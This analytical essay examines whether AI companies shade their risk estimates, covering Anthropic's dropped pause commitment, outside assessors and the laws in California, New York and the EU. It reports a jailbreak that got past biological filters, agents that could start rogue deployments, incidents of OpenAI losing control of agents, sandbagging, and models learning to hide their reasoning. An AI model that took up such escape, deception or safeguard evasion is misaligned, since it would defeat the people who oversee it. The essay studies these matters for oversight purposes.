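Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, questioned this success in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He thought anyone could jailbreak any model with about ten hours of effort. A tester replied that their best-known jailbreak of Anthropic's model had concerned chemical weapons, which the filters weren't meant to cover. The tester's team later got past the biological filters after roughly 40 person-hours and reported the flaw, which has since been fixed.

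Karnofsky thinks the jailbreak goal worked because it was ambitious but achievable, unlike stopping state-backed hackers. In the shading model, an achievable safeguard lowers C. Karnofsky's point is a good argument against triggers that nobody can satisfy, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to remove the pause without replacing it with another trigger. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board's approval to release models above a certain capability. Either would burden the company far less than a pause and so create less pressure to avoid it.

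### Whether a pause would have helped

Karnofsky's second premise is that a pause by one company would achieve little. He thinks some rivals are close enough to the frontier to treat a pause as an opportunity, and that it might help them raise money and hire staff.

He also doubts that a pause would alarm governments, because of what he calls the "grey zone", when a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't yet convince others that it is high. Nine months after activating its precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and despite a large trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused under these conditions would seem to be raising a false alarm.

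Williams and Freund are more optimistic about the signal a pause would send. A company gives up a lot by pausing, so others might believe its warning and act on it. A Risk Report that finds an unacceptable risk but justifies releasing the model anyway wouldn't get the same reaction. The cheap-talk model partly supports this view.

Another objection is that Anthropic treats political support for a pause as something outside its control. I.M.J. McInnis, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that Anthropic's leaders could help create that support by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund similarly think a company that blames a collective action problem should do more to push for regulation.

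Karnofsky replies that the leader of a race is the most credible one to propose stopping it. If Anthropic paused alone and fell behind, others might take its call for a general pause less seriously. He accepts that a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document. While that document stays private, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic follows it.

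Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier AI company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI's August slowdown over Astra is a partial counterexample, though the break-in at Hugging Face also contributed. In November, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models, even though it was no longer bound by its old promise. Mowshowitz had said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The pause has been in the news for less than a week, so it is too early to say whether it will qualify.

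### Whether removing the pause makes reports more honest

Karnofsky writes that under the old policy, people writing a Risk Report would constantly have had to argue either that a model was below the threshold or that its safeguards were good enough. Now they can simply describe the risk. His third premise is that this makes it easier to be honest.

But an honest estimate may not protect anyone if it triggers nothing. Suppose the threshold is 10% and k is 1, as in the earlier examples of the shading model. The company loses 16 by reporting that it has crossed the threshold when the pause is in force, and it still loses 4 without the pause because customers and regulators may react badly.

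| Honest estimate | With the pause | Without the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | Reports just under 10% and continues | Reports just under 10% and continues |
| 13% | Reports just under 10% and continues | Reports 13% and continues |
| 15% | Reports 15% and pauses | Reports 15% and continues |

In this example, removing the pause makes the report honest at 13% but removes the protection at 15%. The change is worthwhile only if readers do something useful with the honest 13% or if the pause at 15% would have done little good. Karnofsky's third premise therefore depends heavily on his second.

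He thinks published reports can influence a company even without a formal trigger. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, colleagues often reminded staff who were considering changes to its filters that they would have to explain any changes in the next update. He expects missed roadmap goals to have consequences too, because they would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. He admits that he can't be sure this kind of pressure will work as well as the threat of a pause.

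Chris Painter of METR liked the greater transparency, but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A threshold that triggers a pause forces someone to decide on a particular day whether the danger has become too great. Risk Reports could each describe slightly more danger than the last without anyone having to make that decision.

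Other pressures remain. Anthropic still wants to sell its models, attract investors and avoid lawsuits, and its chief executive still helps approve the Risk Report. Karnofsky relies on embarrassment to make Anthropic meet its safety goals, but embarrassment strong enough to do that may also make staff reluctant to report that the company has missed them.

Under the new policy, the authors also have different conclusions they could slant. Anthropic has to say whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and it may argue that its models add little to the existing danger from its rivals. Williams and Freund warn that invoking the old escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to understate its own contribution. The same temptation exists under version 3.0. One safeguard is that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must give their approval in such cases.

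Karnofsky claims only that honesty will be easier. This is plausible, because removing one reason to skew an estimate should help somewhat even if several others remain.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Some of the angriest objections were about trust. Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Some had said Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers.

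Written evidence supports part of this. Before the policy was rewritten, a critic complained that it didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read the policy. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had been describing what the text required at the time and hadn't claimed that Anthropic would never change it.

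Thomas thought Hubinger's critics had taken that exchange out of context, but he accepted the broader complaint. In 2023 and 2024, many employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and he called this poor judgement. Karnofsky also accepted that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave, though the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

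This evidence doesn't show that Anthropic should have kept its commitment to pause. Habryka himself thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold the company to account for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the rule. Karnofsky had considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the escape clause, but decided this would teach other companies to scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

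The dispute matters for risk estimates because Anthropic promised candid Risk Reports in the same kind of voluntary policy as its promise to pause. A reader who can't rely on Anthropic's promises therefore has less reason to rely on its reports.

### Rewriting a threshold as a model approaches it

A company can also avoid a trigger by changing the threshold while reporting every test honestly. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing a junior researcher. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

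Opus 4.6 can't have prompted the idea for the new policy, although the timing looks suspicious. Karnofsky had started pushing for the policy a year earlier, and Thomas says staff had wide access to early discussion of a similar policy from January 2025. The expectation that future models would cross the higher thresholds did influence the rewrite, because Karnofsky gives the drawbacks of crossing them as one of his reasons.

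Anthropic has revised the remaining AI research threshold twice since then. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one, which could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic said it meant the rate of progress. This is harder to achieve, because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the speed of the field. The hugobowne summary *Autonomy Threat Models* reports that Anthropic doesn't consider even a fourfold productivity gain enough.

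The July revision, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), settled another doubtful case. If AI progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without help from AI, but that help keeps it at the usual rate, then AI has doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic decided that this doesn't cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture AI progress that is speeding up dramatically and likely to speed up further.

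Both revisions ruled out a reading under which a model would have crossed the threshold sooner. But Anthropic still declared the threshold met in its November share prospectus. Anthropic says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize", and the repeated revisions fit that explanation as well as they fit a wish to avoid crossing it.

Version 3.4 also changed who can check the estimate. Anthropic had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have ordinary clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. The change is understandable because the company is growing and some of the information is very sensitive, but it means fewer people can notice when a conclusion doesn't match the evidence.

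### Reports published since the change

If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should have become more willing to admit unwelcome facts in its reports. Two statements fit this prediction. In April, the company said it was less confident that Claude Mythos Preview was below the AI research threshold than it had been for any earlier model. In August, it again judged that its models hadn't met the threshold, but wrote that "we are less confident in this assessment", SiliconANGLE reported.

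Anthropic also raised some of its risk ratings in August and disclosed that it had left its biological filters off for contractors. It admitted that its after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). According to Webull, Anthropic disclosed that the private reasoning of two models had accidentally affected their rewards in at least 2.7% of training episodes. This kind of mistake could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to its trainers.

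However, Anthropic made embarrassing disclosures well before it dropped the pause commitment. In 2024, it reported that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the "gray zone" remark about Opus 4.6 appeared under the old policy. The first Risk Report under the new policy was worded more confidently about that model than the earlier system card, though it assessed a harder task. The growing doubt in later reports may also just reflect that the models became more capable.

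Critics have accused Anthropic of missing one of the new reporting duties. Under version 3, when the company publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, it must discuss how that model affects the last Risk Report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* (2026) argues that this duty began when the company first gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners, weeks before the public announcement. The case depends on whether giving access to a limited group of organisations counts as public deployment, which Anthropic hasn't defined. A narrow definition would let a company delay its assessment until many outsiders were already using the model.

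A better test of Karnofsky's argument would compare Anthropic's estimates with independent estimates for the same models, before and after February 2026. If the threat of a pause had been pushing Anthropic's estimates down, the gap should have narrowed after the threat was removed. The comparison would need similar outside reviews from before the change, but when Karnofsky wrote his post, Anthropic had almost no experience with such reviews beyond a pilot covering one of its four types of risk.

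## Outside assessors: payment, access and what follows from their findings

An independent estimate of the same model would be a good check on a company's own, but outside assessors have incentives too. These depend on who chooses the assessors, who pays them, what they may see, who can edit or block their reports, and whether the company will invite them back. In the Gujarat experiment, factories no longer chose or paid their own auditors. AI companies still choose their assessors and control what they see, though some of the terms have improved since 2025.

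### Who chooses and who pays

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports evaluating AI models. METR partnered with the developer on twelve of them. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which were not involved in the testing. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but testing an unreleased model or reading its unedited reasoning requires the developer's permission.

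METR accepts no payment for these assessments. It relies mainly on donations, and has never accepted funding from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses a significant amount of free computing that the companies provide. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

By contrast, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, generally asks companies to pay the market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It does so because it thinks a healthy industry should pay its evaluators fairly. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result and takes no grants or investments from companies it assesses. It also bars staff from assessing a company in which they have a financial interest.

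OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. Such a rule prevents a company from directly paying for a favorable result, but an assessor may still hope for another contract.

Although METR has no such contract to lose, it isn't fully independent. Donors could pay for the computing it gets for free, but they can't buy it access to an unreleased model.

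### Who can edit or block a report

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors in the same 2025 document. One excerpt required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research, and treated anything they discovered by using an unreleased model as confidential. Another made the terms of the contract confidential. An assessor bound by all these terms could not have published an alarming result before a launch, or explained what was stopping them, unless OpenAI agreed.

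OpenAI says it reviews these publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several assessors have published reports after such a review. A third excerpt lets researchers publish results from the publicly available version of a model, but by then the company has already decided to release it.

METR had more room to investigate when it reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that nobody had trained the model to silently lose a capability relevant to a threshold, which would be sandbagging by the developer. Another was that METR had enough access to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen. METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It had interviewed only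 one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

Such a checklist raises k, because denying a fact in writing is riskier than leaving it out of a report, especially if an employee may contradict the denial. The checklist can also catch honest mistakes. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Pressure of this kind can teach a model to hide its thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

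METR had to take some other information on trust, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power it had used. It also couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes.

Anthropic had more explicit power over the publication of METR's 2026 review of its evidence on automated research. According to METR, Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact sensitive information, though METR could then disclose that it had made redactions. Anthropic did neither, even though METR concluded that the company's evidence, including its staff survey, was inadequate. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

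An unused veto can still affect a review if the assessor softens the text to avoid provoking one. This doesn't seem to have happened much here, since METR published serious criticisms. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. But METR agreed that the risk was very low, which made the review much less damaging to publish. Anthropic might have responded differently to a review that called the risk high.

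### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored the models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to stop.

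METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments. METR calls this an improvement on earlier agreements that required companies to approve some of its evaluation reports.

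The agreement still gave the companies considerable influence. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the project without anyone announcing that it had taken part. Suppose eight companies join such a project and four have serious problems. If two of those four leave silently, readers see serious problems at two of six companies, a third instead of a half, although every published statement is true. Nothing suggests that a company left METR's project this way, but the terms would have prevented readers from finding out if one had.

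Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this was a subjective judgement and that some interesting supporting details were removed without mention.

METR also admits that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected the project. It was one reason METR offered the silent exit and challenged relatively few redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It nonetheless stands by its conclusions.

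METR's admission is good evidence that dependence on access can influence an outside assessor, because METR had little to gain by making it. The dependence seems to have mainly affected what METR left out. There is no sign that METR changed a measurement, but a reader choosing between the four companies would have learned less than METR knew.

### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and signed a White House accord on outside evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess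 or depend on it financially or operationally.

Such access could let an assessor check internal records that published reports usually leave out, such as those showing which tests staff repeated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to check developers' safety claims.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations in November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the terms of its own agreement in detail.

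| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | It can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
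| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | It sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. They will see selected tests and records and a handful of models, including at least one that is only used internally. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

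Transluce controls what its report says, although OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce is barred from publishing results about internal models. This is a serious limitation, because the public may need a warning most when a company is using a dangerous model that it has not released. But a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee.

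The agreements also make it easier to notice interference. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can disclose how redactions affect its conclusions and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something its staff had said. An OpenAI executive who wanted to hide a bad result would therefore have to consider how the refusal would look.

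These terms are much better than a secret contract with a veto, but they fall short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz points out that Sam Altman pledged employee-level access, whereas Transluce says its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many AI safety researchers. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors.

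Limited access may prevent an assessor from reaching any conclusion. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's four-month project. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions. An inconclusive report could help a company that wants to continue as before, even if the assessor was honest.

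Working inside a company may also create biases. The forensic experts described earlier gave different scores after 15 minutes with a lawyer, and six Apollo staff will work alongside OpenAI's for four months. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest disclosures, which may reduce the temptation to please a possible future employer.

An assessor can also have a stake in a possible sale of its business. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire may still do useful safety research, but its findings would be weaker evidence that an independent party had checked OpenAI's claims.

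### Whether assessors are too dependent on the companies

METR's admission about relationships supports the criticism that assessors go easy on the companies. A reader commented on the Frontier Risk Report that evaluators need the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. This was probably true when outside assessment was entirely optional. Now that companies have publicly promised it, losing a respected assessor would embarrass them more, so assessors have somewhat more bargaining power.

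There are also few organisations that could replace them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of leading AI companies, describes a shortage of qualified assessors. A shortage helps assessors negotiate but makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. If a government excluded everyone with friends or former colleagues at an AI company, it might have to rely on people who didn't know how to test the models properly.

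*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing outside assessors too close to the AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Others told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from AI companies are well suited to evaluating AI.

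The timing contradicts the suggestion that the investigator was already married to an OpenAI board member during the investigation. There is still a wider problem, because people who assess a company may know its staff or later work there. Declaring such ties and excluding people with a direct financial interest would help, but a close friendship can influence an assessor who owns no shares.

Some evidence suggests that METR doesn't simply tell companies what they want to hear. During a 2025 review, its questions led Anthropic to correct an error, and in a 2026 review it criticised Anthropic's main evidence on automated research. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in both reviews and in a third. In the third, METR thought that several of Anthropic's claims about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 were weak without more analysis, yet agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

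An assessor might criticise a company's reasoning but accept its conclusion to preserve the relationship, or because it honestly thinks the company is right for poor reasons. The second explanation seems more likely here, because METR gave independent grounds for agreeing. But the reviews don't show how METR would behave if it thought the risk was high and the company strongly disagreed.

### Whether assessors exaggerate the danger

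The opposite criticism is that assessors are biased towards alarm. Curi reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members consider AI a serious threat to humanity, which could affect how they interpret ambiguous evidence.

METR also depends on donors, some of whom may share that worry, but its supporters are a fairly broad group. They include Longview Philanthropy, which has links to effective altruism, as well as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR has a small contract with the European AI Office too.

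Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that attention also rewards dramatic findings. A test showing that a new model can do something frightening gets more coverage than one showing that it can't, which pressures organisations to run the first kind. This could distort the public's view even if every result is correct. For example, if an assessor runs ten tests and publicises only the two alarming ones, readers may think the model is much more dangerous than the full set suggests.

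Leicht wants to separate testing from advocacy. For-profit companies with less attachment to a cause would run the tests, while governments and civil society groups with no stake in the testing business would decide what to test. Testers would then be less tempted to look for alarming results to promote a cause. But if AI companies were still the main customers, for-profit testers would have a stronger reason to keep them happy.

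METR's published conclusions don't show a consistent bias towards alarm. It agreed with low risk ratings in all three of its reviews of Anthropic's reports, and in the Frontier Risk Report it emphasised that AI agents couldn't yet make a rogue deployment highly robust. The same evidence could have supported a more alarming summary. Worry about AI may still affect which risks METR chooses to study, and its need for access could be hiding a bias towards alarm by giving it a reason to be lenient.

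Two biases in opposite directions won't reliably cancel out. An assessor might spend most of its time looking for catastrophic risks, then word its findings gently to keep access. It would be more useful to give the same model and evidence to assessors with different funding and views, and have them write down their estimates before discussing them. If paid, donor-funded and government assessors agreed, readers could be more confident that neither money nor ideology explained the result.

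### What companies do with adverse findings

Even an honest outside assessment achieves little if the company ignores it. In November 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper that examined whether companies publicly respond to outside assessors' findings. They collected reports that governments' AI institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings in stages.

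| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models, from 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might show a credible hazard under companies' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that also met criteria for significant risk, fixed in advance | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific and proportionate company response on the public record | 154 |

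Companies documented no qualifying response to 86% of the significant findings. To qualify, a response had to be a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly link it to the finding.

This definition is demanding, so companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the warnings. A company might have fixed a flaw quietly for security reasons, fixed it without crediting the person who found it, or found it independently before the outside report appeared. Public records don't show how many findings companies dealt with privately. If they dealt with half of the 154, the share without a response would be 43% rather than 86%.

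The definition probably also excludes some useful responses. Anthropic's correction about pressure on its model's reasoning made its report more accurate, but correcting a report doesn't change a model or add a safeguard. OpenAI says outside reviewers led it to improve its tests of whether criminals could retrain its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes. It published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. Improving a test can greatly affect a later risk estimate, even if it doesn't immediately reduce any danger.

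The study also found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, inspired by oversight in industries such as food, transport and finance.

The study compares findings with later actions, not with a second estimate of the same risk, so none of these figures measures shading. A company could honestly report that its model was dangerous and then do nothing, or understate the danger but fix every flaw that outsiders found. The study also starts with published reports, so it would miss a finding that a company had vetoed or an assessor had decided to leave out.

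The weak public response to outside findings affects the incentive to shade estimates. If an adverse finding rarely leads to an expensive safeguard, a company has little reason to pressure the assessor, and the assessor has little reason to fear the company's reaction. But outside assessment then also does little to deter the company from shading its own estimates. If governments or boards start to act on outside findings, assessments will become more useful, but companies will also have more reason to influence them. So if an assessor earned a good record when its findings had few consequences, that record is limited evidence of how it would behave when a finding could stop a launch.

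## Laws and audit rules, tested against the incentives

A law can increase what an AI company loses by misreporting a risk, and an audit rule can make misreporting easier to catch. By December 2026, California and the European Union had rules relevant to false or slanted risk estimates, and New York's were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Members of Congress had proposed stronger rules, while the White House relied on a voluntary accord with six companies.

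### California's ban on misleading statements

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

The law bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" posed by their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escape control.

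The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The three evaluators described earlier all report 10% when the evidence supports 40%. The one who lies has not acted in good faith, while the one with a bug in the scoring code probably qualifies for the exception. The one who sincerely reasons their way to 10% has acted in good faith, so the case would depend on whether the reasoning was reasonable. SB 53 could therefore punish motivated reasoning when the gap is that large. But if the evidence supported 12% and the evaluator reported 9.9%, a court would find it very hard to call 9.9% unreasonable.

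A report can be misleading even if every number in it is true, so the ban might cover a company that repeats only the tests whose results it dislikes. But SB 53 doesn't require companies to log abandoned or repeated tests. If a company redacts a document, it must keep the unredacted version for five years, but that would help an investigator only if the document had included the missing tests.

The law has other gaps. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so the ban doesn't cover models trained with fewer, no matter how capable they are. Companies also write the frameworks they must comply with, so they can make compliance easier by promising less. They can change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

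Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The law also bans smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

Earlier drafts of the bill were tougher. One version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the final law does not require them. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California Legislature analysis.

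### Employees who disagree

SB 53 protects some employees who think their company has misjudged a risk. A company may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused in them.

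The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees are protected when they report a breach of the law, but only "covered employees" are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This should include many of the staff who write risk estimates, but the paper finds the definition ambiguous.

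Suppose an engineer who maintains the testing software notices that colleagues stopped elicitation early. If the engineer has good reason to think the published report misled readers, they can report a breach. If the engineer only thinks the model is more dangerous than the company believes, their protection may depend on whether maintaining the software counts as assessing risk.

The protection doesn't cover outside assessors because they are not employees. An earlier draft included contractors, but lawmakers removed them. An outside assessor who suspects that an estimate has been shaded therefore has to rely mainly on the terms of its contract. The protection also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists.

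### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), one section of the act, contains the same ban on false or misleading statements, good-faith exception and right to redact. Another section, *Violations* (2026), caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, lawmakers reduced these amounts from $10 million and $30 million.

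The New York state office that administers the act can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). It could perhaps use this power to ask for records of repeated tests. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, large developers also have to file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a required share before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state.

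Judging by its list of sections, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has no section on whistleblowers, so employees in New York would have to rely on the state's general employment law.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta argues that these assurances were "misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public" and that the company failed to follow its own internal policies.

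Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports another allegation, that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing but later acknowledged more than 80 to investigators.

OpenAI disputes this account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident.

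The complaint's introduction focuses on safeguards, monitoring and past incidents. A court can check claims about these against logs and other records. It would find it much harder to decide whether a company honestly believed a model was below a threshold, so a win for California wouldn't show that the state could prove a company had shaded its risk estimate.

Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and its title page cites those laws rather than SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake. The law may not have applied partly because it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after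 the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the original law, asked for a stronger version in August.

In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

Private groups can also use the unfair competition law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four such groups ask a court to order changes at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They don't ask for damages, but an order that slowed testing or development could cost a company far more than SB 53's maximum fine.

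### European rules

The EU's AI Act (2024) allows much larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose these fines if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, including by giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its formal requests. Because negligence is enough, the Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone lied.

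The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These evaluations would work as back-checks, but the act doesn't require the office to check a fixed share of companies' reports.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise that both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators will test models that pose systemic risks, the act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. They also promise to give the independent evaluators enough access, information and time.

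A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

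The exception for similar models gives a company another reason to understate risk, because a company that finds its new model no more dangerous than an older one can avoid having an outsider check that finding. The exception for companies that fail to find an assessor is reasonable given the shortage, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that no good assessor would accept.

### Federal bills

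Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

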